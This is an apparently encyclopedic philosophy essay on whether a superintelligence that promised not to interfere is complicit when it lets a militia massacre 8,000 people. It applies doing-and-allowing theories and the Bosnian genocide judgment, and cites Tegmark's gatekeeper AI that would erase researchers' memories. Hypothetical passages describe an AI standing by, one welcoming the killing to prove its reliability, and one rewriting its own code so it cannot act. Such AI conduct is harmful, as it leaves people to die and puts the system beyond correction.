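# Would a superintelligence that lets a massacre happen be complicit in it?

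## The case: a powerful guarantor, a promise not to interfere, and a massacre

Complicity is secondary responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. A getaway driver, for example, is complicit in a bank robbery. Cases in which bystanders do nothing are harder, such as neighbours who watch a killing from their windows, or a government that knows of a genocide across its border and sends nobody. Moral philosophers disagree about what such bystanders are guilty of, and courts have ruled on some of these cases. Much of the argument is about the limits of human bystanders, who often do not know what is happening, lack the strength to stop it, or would risk their lives by trying.

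A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person or human institution at nearly every task, might have none of these limits. It might also have promised not to interfere, which is a reason to stand by that few human bystanders have had. People who feared being ruled by it could ask for such a promise, to cover whatever they did to one another. If it agreed and some of them then began a massacre, it could stop them only by breaking its promise.

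### The Valley

The Valley is a self-governing territory of 100,000 people. Some years ago a superintelligence promised never to act there, whatever happened, and the Valley's assembly accepted. This non-interference promise makes the Valley a protected domain, meaning a community that humans govern and that the superintelligence has promised to stay out of. The superintelligence is the guarantor of the agreement, with the power to enforce or suspend it.

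One morning a militia starts killing the members of a minority of 8,000 people. The guarantor knows at once. It could disable every weapon in the Valley within a second without hurting anyone. It keeps its promise not to interfere, and the killing continues.

The numbers have a precedent in the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces took the "safe area" and killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. The massacre became part of a case that Bosnia had already brought against Serbia over the war's atrocities. The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007) is a useful comparison for the guarantor because it concerns a powerful outsider and a massacre that others carried out. The court counts killings as genocide only if the killers intend to destroy at least a substantial part of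 a group, though that part may live in a small area. Killings without this intent may still be crimes against humanity. "Atrocity" covers both, and the guarantor's problem is much the same in either case.

### Earlier versions of the guarantor

Writers on AI have imagined similar powers before, usually with a different reason for holding back. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a "gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another one while interfering as little as possible. It would watch researchers, discourage them, and if necessary erase their memories of their progress. It is "completely indifferent" to everything else. Tegmark says it would not try to stop humans from causing great suffering or even from going extinct, so it would not stop the massacre in the Valley.

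Tegmark's "protector god" does care. It tries to make people happy while letting them feel in control of their own fate, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Tegmark suggests it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke in the 1930s. But it lets some preventable suffering happen, because too many lucky escapes would reveal its existence. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who knew of German submarine attacks in advance but acted on only a fraction of them to protect their secret. This guarantor might stop the massacre if it could make the rescue look like an accident.

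Two more of Tegmark's scenarios include places that resemble the Valley. One has human-only zones, which exist because their owners agreed never to sell land to non-humans. The superintelligent AIs outside have agreed among themselves to protect only property, so violence inside the zones can continue. The other has a "benevolent dictator" AI that divides the Earth into sectors with their own local rules but bans harming other people in all of them. None of these scenarios has a superintelligence that stands by because it promised the people in danger not to interfere.

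The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued against a complete hands-off rule in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He worried about a future of separate digital communities, each behind unbreakable defences, where one might become a "hell polis" whose ruling class creates and tortures trillions of victims while outsiders are unable to intervene. He proposed the Sysop, an AI that would act as a single operating system for the whole Solar System and step in whenever anyone tried to abuse another sentient being. Even if Earth became a refuge for people who wanted to live without advanced technology, he expected the Sysop to keep a presence there, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there", to prevent a hell polis. The Valley's agreement, by contrast, makes no exception for preventing atrocities.

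Yudkowsky's case for the Sysop, however, depended on its predicted results, not on principle. Proof that the Sysop would not help, or that hell polises would never arise, would have removed that case. This kind of argument can justify a power to intervene, but it does not establish what a guarantor owes to victims after promising not to use that power.

An essay by the Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold, on whether AI will eventually have to police human values, helps explain why anyone would want such a promise. Price and Vold hold that safe machines must be ethically better than humans, since humans do terrible things to each other. Yet people who entrust themselves to such "moral guides and gatekeepers" might give up their autonomy and end in "a well-curated moral zoo". Price and Vold leave the choice open, but they grant that losing some freedoms is no loss, and their first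 example is the freedom to keep slaves. If so, autonomy is a weak reason for tolerating a massacre, although it may be a good reason for keeping a guarantor out of nearly everything else.

A related dispute became public in November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Leaders at Meta and OpenAI opposed this view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to attribute a surrender of free will to him. Amodei also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, as Castro (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

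### Five stipulations

In the Valley case, the guarantor knows of the massacre, has the power to stop it, would lose almost nothing by doing so, is the only possible rescuer, and has promised not to act. Changing any of these five facts can change the verdict on its conduct.

Knowledge matters because a guarantor that did not know of the killing could at worst be negligent for not having looked. Real cases are rarely so clear. *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* (Law Times) says that the judges in the Bosnian case saw no evidence that Serbian authorities could clearly foresee the genocide, but thought that the deep hatred between the two sides should have alerted them to the possibility. The International Court of Justice also dated the killers' intent to destroy the group to about 12 or 13 July 1995, after the town had fallen, and said that this date might affect Serbia's obligations.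 The guarantor in this case cannot plead such uncertainty, because it knows what the militia is doing while most of the 8,000 are still alive.

A guarantor can be required to do only what is in its power. Under the Genocide Convention, the treaty that Bosnia relied on, a state must take all measures reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but according to Law Times it has no obligation to succeed. The 2007 judgment tied this duty to a state's capacity to influence the killers, wherever they are. Serbia had some influence because the Bosnian Serb leadership depended heavily on its money and military support. A guarantor that could only plead with the militia would fulfil its duty by pleading, even if everyone died. The Valley's guarantor can prevent the massacre by itself, so it cannot argue in its defence that it tried and failed.

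Rescue would take the guarantor only one second, so it lacks the excuse that most people rely on most of the time. In the 3:16 AM interview *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard gives the example of running a marathon for a life-saving charity. She has a moral reason to run, and perhaps no strong reason not to, but nobody is entitled to demand a justification or blame her if she stays at home. One plausible explanation is that a marathon takes months of a person's life, and people are allowed to keep a good part of their lives for themselves.

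Rescue must also do little harm to other people. If the guarantor could stop the militia only by bombing a town, it would have to kill some people to save others, and many who believe in a duty of rescue (the duty to save others from grave harm when little would be lost by doing so) would no longer think the duty applied. In the Valley, the guarantor can stop the massacre without hurting anyone, including the militia. The only possible harm left is whatever follows when a guarantor is known to break its promises.

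The guarantor's promise conflicts with saving the 8,000 because there is no one else to rescue them. If a neighbouring state had troops at the border, ready and willing to march, the guarantor could keep its promise and the 8,000 would still live.

Without the promise, the guarantor would be letting thousands of people die for no reason, and hardly anyone would defend it. The promise gives it a reason not to intervene, and the community had a sensible motive for wanting that promise. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) discusses the worry that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, much as kind owners dominate their pets, and would make them less free, though Luck thinks this might not be so bad. A promise not to interfere answers only part of that worry, because the guarantor still has the power it has promised not to use.

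It is harder to say how much the promise weighs. Most promises create a pro tanto duty, one that has real weight but that a stronger duty can outweigh. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should still stop to help at a car crash. Some philosophers doubt that a wicked promise, one it would be seriously wrong to keep, creates any duty. It also matters who can release the guarantor from the promise. A claim-holder is someone to whom a duty is owed and whom a failure to perform it would wrong. Claim-holders can usually waive their claims, which frees the other party. The assembly accepted the promise for the whole Valley, so the 8,000 appear to be among its claim-holders. A woman who screams for help while the militia breaks down her door seems to waive whatever claim she had to be left alone, but it is less clear whether she can waive anyone else's.

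### Three charges

The complaint that the guarantor "let it happen" can mean that it committed the massacre, that it was an accomplice, or that it failed to rescue the victims. People often confuse these charges, but the International Court of Justice considered them separately in the Bosnian case. It asked first whether the genocide at Srebrenica was Serbia's own act, then whether Serbia was responsible for any of the related acts listed in the Genocide Convention, including complicity, and finally whether Serbia had met its duty to prevent and punish genocide. The court cleared Serbia of committing genocide and of complicity in it, but held that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent it. In law, then, an outsider that neither commits a massacre nor is complicit in it can still be responsible for failing to prevent it.

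The least plausible charge against the guarantor is that it committed the massacre. The militia does the harm because it is the source of the deaths, as someone who pushes a swimmer under is the source of a drowning, while the guarantor allows the harm by failing to stop it. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh, reports that consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results alone, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and that almost all their opponents disagree. But even if the consequentialists are right, the guarantor has done something as bad as carrying out the massacre without having carried it out. The charge would gain some force if the guarantor had earlier confiscated the minority's rifles, because it would then have enabled the harm by removing an obstacle that might have stopped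 the militia.

Complicity requires a link between the guarantor and the militia's wrong, and theories differ over whether that link must be a causal contribution, a shared purpose or something looser. The guarantor supplied no weapons and does not want anyone to die. But the militia knew of the promise and may not have dared to start the massacre without it.

The guarantor can be accused of failing to rescue even if it has no link to the militia. Suppose a flood were about to kill the 8,000 instead, and the guarantor could hold back the water as easily as it could disable the weapons. Nobody could accuse it of complicity, because there would be no wrongdoer to assist, but the charge of failing to rescue would still stand. So even if the guarantor were fully cleared of complicity in the massacre, it could still be guilty of failing to rescue the victims.

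### Wrongness and blame

An omission can be wrong without the agent being to blame for it. It is wrong if the agent ought to have acted, but blame also depends on facts about the agent, such as what it knew, what it could control, and whether it is the kind of thing that can deserve blame. A lifeguard who watches the water carefully but mistakes a drowning boy for a boy at play has failed to do what the job required, yet most people would hesitate to blame the lifeguard. Blame is doubtful for a different reason in the case of Tegmark's gatekeeper, whose designers gave it a single goal that took no account of human suffering. If it let the Valley's minority die, the blame might belong to the designers.

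The guarantor cannot plead ignorance or weakness, because the stipulations rule out both. It can still appeal to its promise, either as a justification, which would make standing by the right thing to do, or as an excuse, which would leave standing by wrong but reduce or remove the guarantor's blame. The questions are therefore whether the guarantor is guilty of anything and whether the promise changes that.

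## The difference between doing harm and allowing it

In everyday speech, the militia kills the 8,000 and the guarantor lets them die. Philosophers who accept that description disagree about what makes it true and how much it counts in the guarantor's favor. Many defend the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that people need a stronger justification for doing harm than for allowing it. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Philippa Foot illustrates the doctrine's appeal with a driver who is hurrying to save five people from the tide. If the driver hears of one more person in a different danger but has no time to save that person as well, most people think it right to drive on. But if that person is stuck on the narrow road, and the driver can reach the five only by running him over, driving on seems wrong, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

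Moral judgement easily gets into descriptions of the guarantor's conduct. Bennett (1980) points out in *Morality and Consequences* that whether someone "killed" a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was that person's job. Someone outraged by the guarantor may likewise say that it killed the 8,000 and mean only that it should have saved them. The certainty of the deaths does not settle whether the guarantor killed them or let them die. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the only person able to water a plant guarantees its death by leaving it dry, while a poisoner whose doses had a one-in-five chance of failing has still killed. The guarantor also cannot claim that it caused nothing, since on most current theories of causation the failure to water the plant is a cause of its death.

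### Would it have happened anyway?

The guarantor seems merely to allow the massacre, because the massacre would have happened without it. Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* takes the simplest version of this test from Shelly Kagan, who compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had never existed. A swimmer whom someone pushes under would have lived if the pusher had never existed, whereas a swimmer who gets into trouble alone would have drowned even if the person watching from the bank had never existed. If the militia would have risen in a world without superintelligence, the guarantor is like the watcher.

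Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, also gives a counterexample to the test. A king's youngest son wastes his inheritance and has to ask his elder brother, now king, for food. The brother refuses, and he starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so under the test the new king killed him, although he plainly only let him die. The same mistake could arise in the Valley. Suppose that without the guarantor, a larger neighbour would have annexed the Valley long ago and disarmed everyone in it. The 8,000 would then be alive if the guarantor had never existed, so under the test the guarantor killed them.

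Narrower versions of the test remove only the agent's presence on the day, or only its power to act. They give the expected verdict on the guarantor, since the militia would still have gone from house to house if the guarantor had been offline that morning. But they give the wrong verdict on the militia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Frances Howard-Snyder in which an SS officer called Franz tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The test implies that Franz, like any militiaman with a comrade ready to take his place, merely allowed his victim to die. If the fact that the killing would have happened anyway does not clear the militiaman, it cannot be what clears the guarantor.

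Kagan also considers comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had reacted differently. This comparison removes the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, because the 8,000 would have lived if the guarantor had reacted differently.

The idea behind the test may keep its moral appeal despite these counterexamples. A guarantor that never existed would bear no responsibility for the massacre. The real one left events in the Valley as they would have been without it, so it may seem to have contributed no more. Jonathan Bennett replies, in a later book quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it takes a muddle to think "I could have prevented it, but I did not" is much like "I had nothing to do with it". The massacre in the Valley is a consequence of how the guarantor chose to use its powers, and without a guarantor there would have been no such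 choice.

### Starting a harm and letting it run

Foot looks at the sequence of events that actually led to a death, the kind a coroner identifies when giving a cause of death, rather than at imagined alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes four ways a person can be related to such a sequence. A person does harm by initiating the sequence (setting it going) or sustaining it (keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped). A person allows harm by enabling the sequence (removing an obstacle that would have stopped it) or forbearing to prevent it (not taking a step that would have stopped it).

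The militia starts the massacre in the Valley. The guarantor would sustain it by sending ammunition when the militia ran out, and would enable it by clearing a roadblock that kept the trucks away from the minority's villages. In the plain case it does neither, so it allows the massacre by forbearing to prevent it. Passivity alone doesn't make this a case of allowing, because a passive person can still do the harm himself. Foot's example is an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up.

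Warren Quinn raised a difficulty about timing. A man regularly fires up his aged neighbour's furnace before the fuel runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man has let him die, yet it is odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before the man left. The same difficulty arises for the guarantor, which resolved to stay out of the Valley years before there was a militia. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* answers that the order of events is irrelevant and the test is whether the harmful sequence is "appropriately independent" of the agent's behaviour. But this cannot mean causally independent, since the victims would usually have lived if the agent had behaved differently, and the paper concludes that Foot's account is incomplete. If the militia in the Valley dared to begin only because of the guarantor's promise, the massacre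 is less independent of the guarantor than a flood would be.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) defends the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction, and he draws the line between them differently, according to the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. One contribution is less direct than another if it explains the harm only by explaining the other. If the guarantor spent the morning managing power grids on another continent, that work explains the deaths only by explaining why it did not disable the weapons. Its most direct contribution is therefore an inaction, so it allows the massacre.

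Quinn makes an exception that would matter for a guarantor with worse motives. A train passenger on his way to save some people from drowning sees someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train but lets it run on because he wants to reach his destination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Quinn counts this as a killing, because the train acts as the passenger's agent and takes him where he wants to go. If he had left the train running for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only have allowed the death.

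Quinn's exception does not cover the guarantor in the Valley, which holds back to keep its word and would be glad if a neighbouring army stopped the militia. A different guarantor might want the massacre to go on because nothing would better prove to other communities how reliably it kept its promises. It would be using the killing much as the passenger uses the train. But a militia, unlike a train, has a will of its own, so Quinn's exception would have to be extended to make this guarantor a killer. Foot can condemn it without reclassifying its conduct as killing. She considers someone who deliberately lets a beggar die in order to use his body for a procedure that would save many lives, and holds that a person who aims at an evil cannot justify it by pointing out that someone or something else started it.

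Bennett objects that Quinn takes the difference between action and inaction for granted. Quinn does not explain why failing to help is not an action, or why pushing a boulder is not a failure to leave it alone.

### Counting the ways to let it happen

Bennett had an answer of his own, which aims to draw the line without any moral judgement or reliance on how people use words. Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention*, explains it with a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In one story a man pushes the vehicle and it rolls to its destruction. In the other it is already rolling, and he does not put a rock in its way. The test has three steps:

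1. Collect the relevant facts about everything except the agent's conduct at that moment.
2. Find the least informative fact about the agent's conduct that, added to these, guarantees the outcome. In one story this is that the man pushed the vehicle hard enough to start it. In the other it is that he did not put the rock in the way. (That he turned and walked off would also guarantee the crash, but it is more informative than necessary.)
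3. Work out what share of the ways in which he could have moved would have made that fact true. If it is a tiny share, he made the crash happen. If it is nearly all of them, he allowed it.

For the last step, Bennett compares how specific the movements are rather than counting them, because there are infinitely many ways to kick the rock into the vehicle's path and infinitely many ways not to. Each way of kicking it there has many near misses that are just as specific, and countless other movements are nothing like a kick.

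By Bennett's test, the guarantor allows the massacre. The militia is at the doors and there is no other rescuer, so the guarantor's failure to stop the militia is enough to guarantee the deaths, and almost everything it could do in that second would leave the militia unstopped. This verdict is less secure than the one about a man with a rock. Bennett can compare movements because space and time have objective measures, and in 1980 he thought that considering only bodily movement left out nothing that mattered. But a superintelligence may have no body. Disabling the weapons looks like one narrow option among a vast number, yet it is hard to say how to measure what share of the options it makes up.

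The best-known objections concern people who keep still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Quinn's version of an example that Bennett himself devised, in which Henry is in a room full of dust. If he stays still, the dust will settle, close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement will prevent this. Henry seems to let Bill die by staying still, but Bennett's test implies that he kills him, because almost everything else Henry could do would save Bill. Suppose, similarly, that the militia in the Valley were so nervous that the slightest sign of activity by the guarantor, anywhere in the world, would send them home. By Bennett's test, a silent guarantor would then count as doing harm, although the militia's nervousness seems irrelevant to the question.

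Bennett accepts the result about Henry. He points out that someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest, and stays there while that person suffocates, does harm by keeping still. He thinks people expect someone who keeps still to be only allowing what results, because it is hard to construct a case in which keeping still is almost the only way to produce the outcome.

Howard-Snyder's objection is harder to answer. Sassan, an assassin, shoots Victor dead. A second assassin, Baxter, was watching and would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. Victor would still have died under most of Sassan's other options, so Bennett's test implies that Sassan merely let him die. Bennett replied that Sassan at least made Victor die when he did rather than later, but Howard-Snyder adjusts the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed him at the same instant. The Stanford Encyclopedia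 of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* mention Woollard's repair, which is to consider whether most of the agent's other options would have changed the relevant fact about the agent's conduct, rather than whether they would have prevented the death. Most of Sassan's other options did not involve pulling the trigger, so he does harm. Most of the guarantor's options did not involve disabling the weapons, so it still allows harm.

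Bennett himself thought that the distinction, once clear, has no moral weight. Conduct that leads to a disaster can hardly be less bad just because most of the alternatives would have led to it too. He argued that letting die usually seems better than killing because saving someone tends to demand more of a person than not killing does. Being banished to Liechtenstein is harder than being banished from it, because having to stay in one small place leaves so little choice. Requirements to help likewise limit people to a small share of their options, all of which may be painful or expensive, while prohibitions on harming usually leave plenty of easy alternatives.

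Kamm's trolley case is a good argument against Bennett's neutral view. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and five others are standing on a side track. If killing were no worse than letting die, a bystander at the switch would be permitted either to turn the trolley or to leave it on course. But it seems clear that the bystander must not turn it.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm helps the guarantor little if Kamm is right, and not at all if Bennett is. Bennett's explanation of why letting die usually seems better than killing does not apply to the guarantor, since rescue takes one second. He also describes a case close to the Valley. Ten people each control a closed switch in a circuit, and each has a selfish reason to keep it closed. When the dynamo starts, the current will cause an atrocity unless someone opens a switch, and nobody does. Bennett holds that each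 of the ten is fully to blame and that their number does not reduce anyone's share. If there were only one switch, one person's inaction would determine whether the atrocity happened, as the guarantor's does.

### Imposing on other people

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, believes that the distinction matters because of what belongs to whom. In one example, Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he gets to hospital at once. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot move. Bob could save Victor by parking his car in the boulder's path, but it seems permissible for him to drive on. If the boulder is instead blocking the road, it seems wrong for Bob to push it down the slope on to Victor, even to save his own life.

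Woollard's account of the difference develops Foot's. Some facts, such as the fact that a boulder rolled down a hill, are "substantial", meaning they are fit to be part of a sequence leading to harm. Facts about what did not happen, or what was not there, are normally only background conditions. Someone does harm if a fact about their behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm if all the relevant facts about their behaviour are background conditions. Ownership also matters. If Bob drives away a car that is shielding Victor, he merely allows the harm if the car is his own, but does harm if it is Victor's, because the loss of protection that belonged to the victim counts as part of the sequence.

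In the Valley, the relevant fact is that the guarantor did not disable the weapons. Because this is a fact about something that did not happen, and the missing protection was the guarantor's own power, the guarantor allows the massacre. Woollard remarks that people hesitate to say that someone did or allowed a harm that ran wholly through another person's independent will. Taken strictly, this might mean that the guarantor did not even allow the massacre. But denying that would be as strange as denying that a police officer who watches a lynching allows it.

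According to Blair's (2015) review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard's later book refines her account so that a fact about what did not happen is substantial if it is contrary to normal expectations. That is why the absent actor does harm to the audience. If the guarantor routinely stopped massacres everywhere, its failure to stop one might be surprising enough to count as doing harm. In the Valley, everyone expects it to stay out because it has promised to, so it only allows the harm. Blair doubts that expectations should have this role. In a war where bombs that suck the oxygen from the air are common, nobody is surprised by the lack of oxygen after an explosion, but whoever sets off such a bomb has certainly done harm. If Blair is right, the promise may still help to justify the guarantor's conduct, but it should not decide whether the guarantor did harm or allowed it.

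Woollard's case for the doctrine's moral importance begins with the idea that something belongs to a person only if that person has a special say over it. Doing harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim, which Woollard calls causal imposition. A duty to prevent harm requires people to make their bodies or property available for someone else's use, which is normative imposition. Unless people have some protection against both, nothing can belong to them, not even their bodies.

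Quinn had similarly argued that if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not shown what was special about rights against interference, since an arbitrary priority for rights over the upper half of the body would also give people some say over what happens to them. The idea of imposition is meant to provide the missing explanation.

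Woollard's argument is a good defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, but it does little to defend a superintelligence that lets a massacre happen. Woollard describes allowing harm as ordinarily permissible when every alternative would require a sacrifice, but says that strong reasons can override this permission. Similarly, a car still belongs to its owner even if the owner has to use it to take a heart-attack victim to hospital. Blair reports that Woollard's book goes further and requires people to make large one-off sacrifices in emergencies, so that someone may have to rescue a drowning child even if it means breaking an arm.

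Kamm's reasons for treating letting die more leniently than killing lead to a similar result. The victim loses only life that the agent's help would have given him, and saving him would mean interfering with the agent. Both points hold in the Valley, but the interference would last one second, and it is doubtful whether a machine has the sort of personal life that a permission to refuse help protects.

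### Two drownings in a bathtub

The most famous argument that the distinction has no moral importance comes from Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, an attack on the medical rule that doctors may sometimes let patients die but may never kill them. Smith will inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but he sees his cousin slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. With its unstated premise filled in, the argument is:

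1. The two cases are exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Jones behaves no better than Smith.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Jones would have behaved better than Smith.
4. So killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Rachels imagines Jones protesting that he only stood there and watched, and calls this "no defense at all".

Kamm rejects the second premise. She thinks that if killing the man responsible were the only way to bring the drowned boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. If so, there is a moral difference between them, although it concerns what others may do to them afterwards. By the same test, if destroying those responsible would bring the 8,000 back, it might be permissible to kill the militiamen but wrong to destroy the guarantor.

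Bennett agrees with Rachels's conclusion but distrusts his argument for it. He says that in cases this wicked, people cannot expect to notice "every little drop of moral difference". He prefers a less extreme pair of cases about an African village about to lose its water. In the first, a man could pay for a well with a tenth of his income but doesn't. In the second, he goes to court to claim a trust fund that would otherwise have paid for the well, because he needs the money to make up for losing a tenth of his income. Bennett expects most people to judge the two men alike, whether harshly or leniently.

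Kagan objects to the third premise, and his objection has some force because he does not want to save the distinction. The premise assumes that each morally relevant factor adds a fixed amount to the goodness or badness of an act, whatever else is true. But factors might combine differently, for instance by multiplying, so that a factor could matter greatly in one case and not at all in another. If the bathtub cases prove that the distinction never matters, then by the same reasoning the two versions of Foot's driver case should prove that it always does. Bennett would resist, because he holds that a basic moral reason, one that does not depend on special circumstances, must count in every case where it is present.

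Foot can agree that Jones is as bad as Smith. Charity and the special care owed to children oblige Jones to pull the boy out, and nothing excuses him from doing so. Smith breaks a duty not to interfere and Jones breaks a duty to help, but the breaches are equally bad in this case. In other cases, something may cancel the duty to help but not the duty not to interfere, as it does for the driver who has five people to save.

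### Justification and blame

Quinn's reply to Rachels is the most useful one for judging the guarantor. On his view, the distinction between doing and allowing harm affects how much it takes to justify an act, but does not settle how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. In his example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have a right against the police entering their homes without permission and a right against other citizens doing so. The right against the police is easier to override, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a private citizen. Quinn explains that blame depends "very much more on motive and expected harm" than on how easily the right can be overridden.

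Allowing harm without justification can therefore be as bad as killing. The guarantor's motive is much better than Jones's, since it wants to keep its word and gains nothing from the deaths, but the expected harm in its case is 8,000 times as great.

The distinction still affects what the promise has to outweigh. If the guarantor had promised to shoot the 8,000 itself, the promise would have to override their right not to be killed. A promise to stay out has to override only their claim to be helped, which Foot and Quinn both regard as generally weaker. That claim may still be very strong, and Foot says that people often have "a strict duty to prevent harm to others". Her driver may leave one person to die because five others would drown if he stopped to help. But nobody, in the Valley or outside it, will die if the guarantor disables the weapons.

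Most of these accounts imply that the guarantor allowed the massacre, which is a good answer to the charge that it committed one. But this does not show that the guarantor was permitted to stand by. Whether someone may allow a harm depends partly on what they would have to give up to prevent it, and the guarantor could have prevented the massacre by spending one second and breaking a promise.

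## When standing by follows from something the guarantor did earlier

The claim that the guarantor only allowed the massacre rests on what it did that morning. But a superintelligence that has dealt with the Valley for years has probably shaped events there, and it may have made the 8,000 easier to kill. Suppose that it had earlier done one of these things:

- It confiscated the minority's rifles during an effort to calm the region.
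- It persuaded neighbouring states to disband their armies and the United Nations to withdraw its peacekeepers, so that nobody else could come to the rescue.
- It had been running a shield over the minority's villages that stopped bullets and shells, and it switched the shield off.
- It rewrote its own code so that it can no longer act in the Valley.

On the morning of the massacre it then stands by, just as it does in the plain case.

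### Safety nets

Foot would count switching off the shield as enabling the massacre, and therefore as allowing it. Many philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses such examples as "safety net" cases, after the person who pulls away a net from under someone who is falling. The agent acts, but not on the victim. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. If removing a barrier only ever allows harm, then someone who shoots a person with such a gun only allows the harm.

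Philosophers treat these cases in four main ways. Quinn and Bennett count them all as doing harm, because the victim dies as a result of something the agent did. On their view, the guarantor does harm by switching off the shield. But they have trouble explaining the case of a doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others who need it, because the doctor seems to let the first patient die rather than kill him.

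Samuel Rickless counts all the cases as allowing harm, which fits the doctor but not the hangman. Pulling the lever that opens a trapdoor under an innocent man with a noose around his neck is surely killing him. Rickless replies that nothing threatened the man until the lever moved, so the hangman started the harmful sequence himself. The militia is a threat with its own source, so Rickless would presumably say that the guarantor allowed the massacre.

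McMahan and Woollard hold that some removals do harm and others allow it. Others put safety-net cases in a third category. Matthew Hanser holds that preventing people from being saved is normally no worse than allowing harm, but is worse if the resources they need do not belong to the agent. Timothy Hall, who calls these cases denials of resources, also thinks that much depends on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it.

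Ownership is a good reason to judge the guarantor more harshly for confiscating the rifles or sending away the peacekeepers than for switching off its own shield. Barry and Øverland's ranking matters less, since leaving the shield on would have required almost no sacrifice from the guarantor, and even a weak duty can demand a sacrifice that small. But the ranking affects how strong a promise would have to be to justify switching off the shield.

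### Whose shield, and was it working?

The mixed view gives the most detailed guidance about the shield. McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* examines the removal of life-supporting aid or protection to find what separates killing from letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of his cases. In Burning Building, someone jumps from a tall burning building. A firefighter places a self-standing net below and leaves to help elsewhere, but the jumper's enemy removes the net. In Impoverished Village, a man has given his accountant power of attorney and learns that, because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away 10% of his income to save lives in a remote village. He phones to stop the payment. The enemy seems to kill the jumper, while the man seems only to let the villagers die.

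McMahan explains the difference by who provided the protection, whether it sustains itself or needs more from the agent, and whether it is already operating. Withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided it and it either needs the agent's continued effort or is not yet operating. The enemy did not provide the net, so he kills. The man on the phone meets both conditions, because he was the source of the money and it had not yet reached anyone.

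Applied to the shield, McMahan's rule gives these results:

| Who provided the shield | How it runs | Is it already stopping shells? | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guarantor | Needs the guarantor's constant effort | Yes or no | Allows harm |
| The guarantor | Runs by itself | No | Allows harm |
| The guarantor | Runs by itself | Yes | Does harm |
| The minority or another state | Either way | Yes or no | Does harm |

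It is hard to judge whether protection is already operating when a shield works by deterrence. If the militia never attacks because the shield is there, the shield protects people every day without stopping a single shell. If deterrence counts as operating, the second row of the table changes from allowing harm to doing it. The rule also has trouble with the hangman, because it may imply that he merely let the man die if he owns the trapdoor.

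Given the factor of self-sustenance, an engineer as able as the guarantor could ensure that withdrawing its protection counts as allowing harm rather than doing it, by building only shields that need its constant attention. This design choice seems unlikely to make much difference to what it owes the people under the shields.

### Letting yourself do harm

Under McMahan's rule, confiscating the rifles counts as doing harm rather than allowing it, because the guarantor did not provide them. But the confiscation happened years ago, and it is less clear how it affects what the guarantor must do now. Jason Hanna's Poisoner case raises the same problem. One morning, an agent puts poison in a teapot from which someone drinks every afternoon. The victim will die unless the agent warns them. Hanna points out that keeping quiet would be a failure to prevent the agent's earlier behaviour from becoming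 a killing, not a killing in itself.

In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh discusses two variants. In one, the poisoner has time either to warn the victim or to save two strangers from drowning. If all three were strangers in danger, most people would save the two, but here the poisoner seems obliged to warn the victim. In the other, two people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by running over a stranger trapped on the road. If letting them drink were as bad as killing them, it would be better to kill the stranger, yet that seems wrong. Letting yourself do harm therefore seems harder to justify than merely allowing harm, but easier to justify than doing it.

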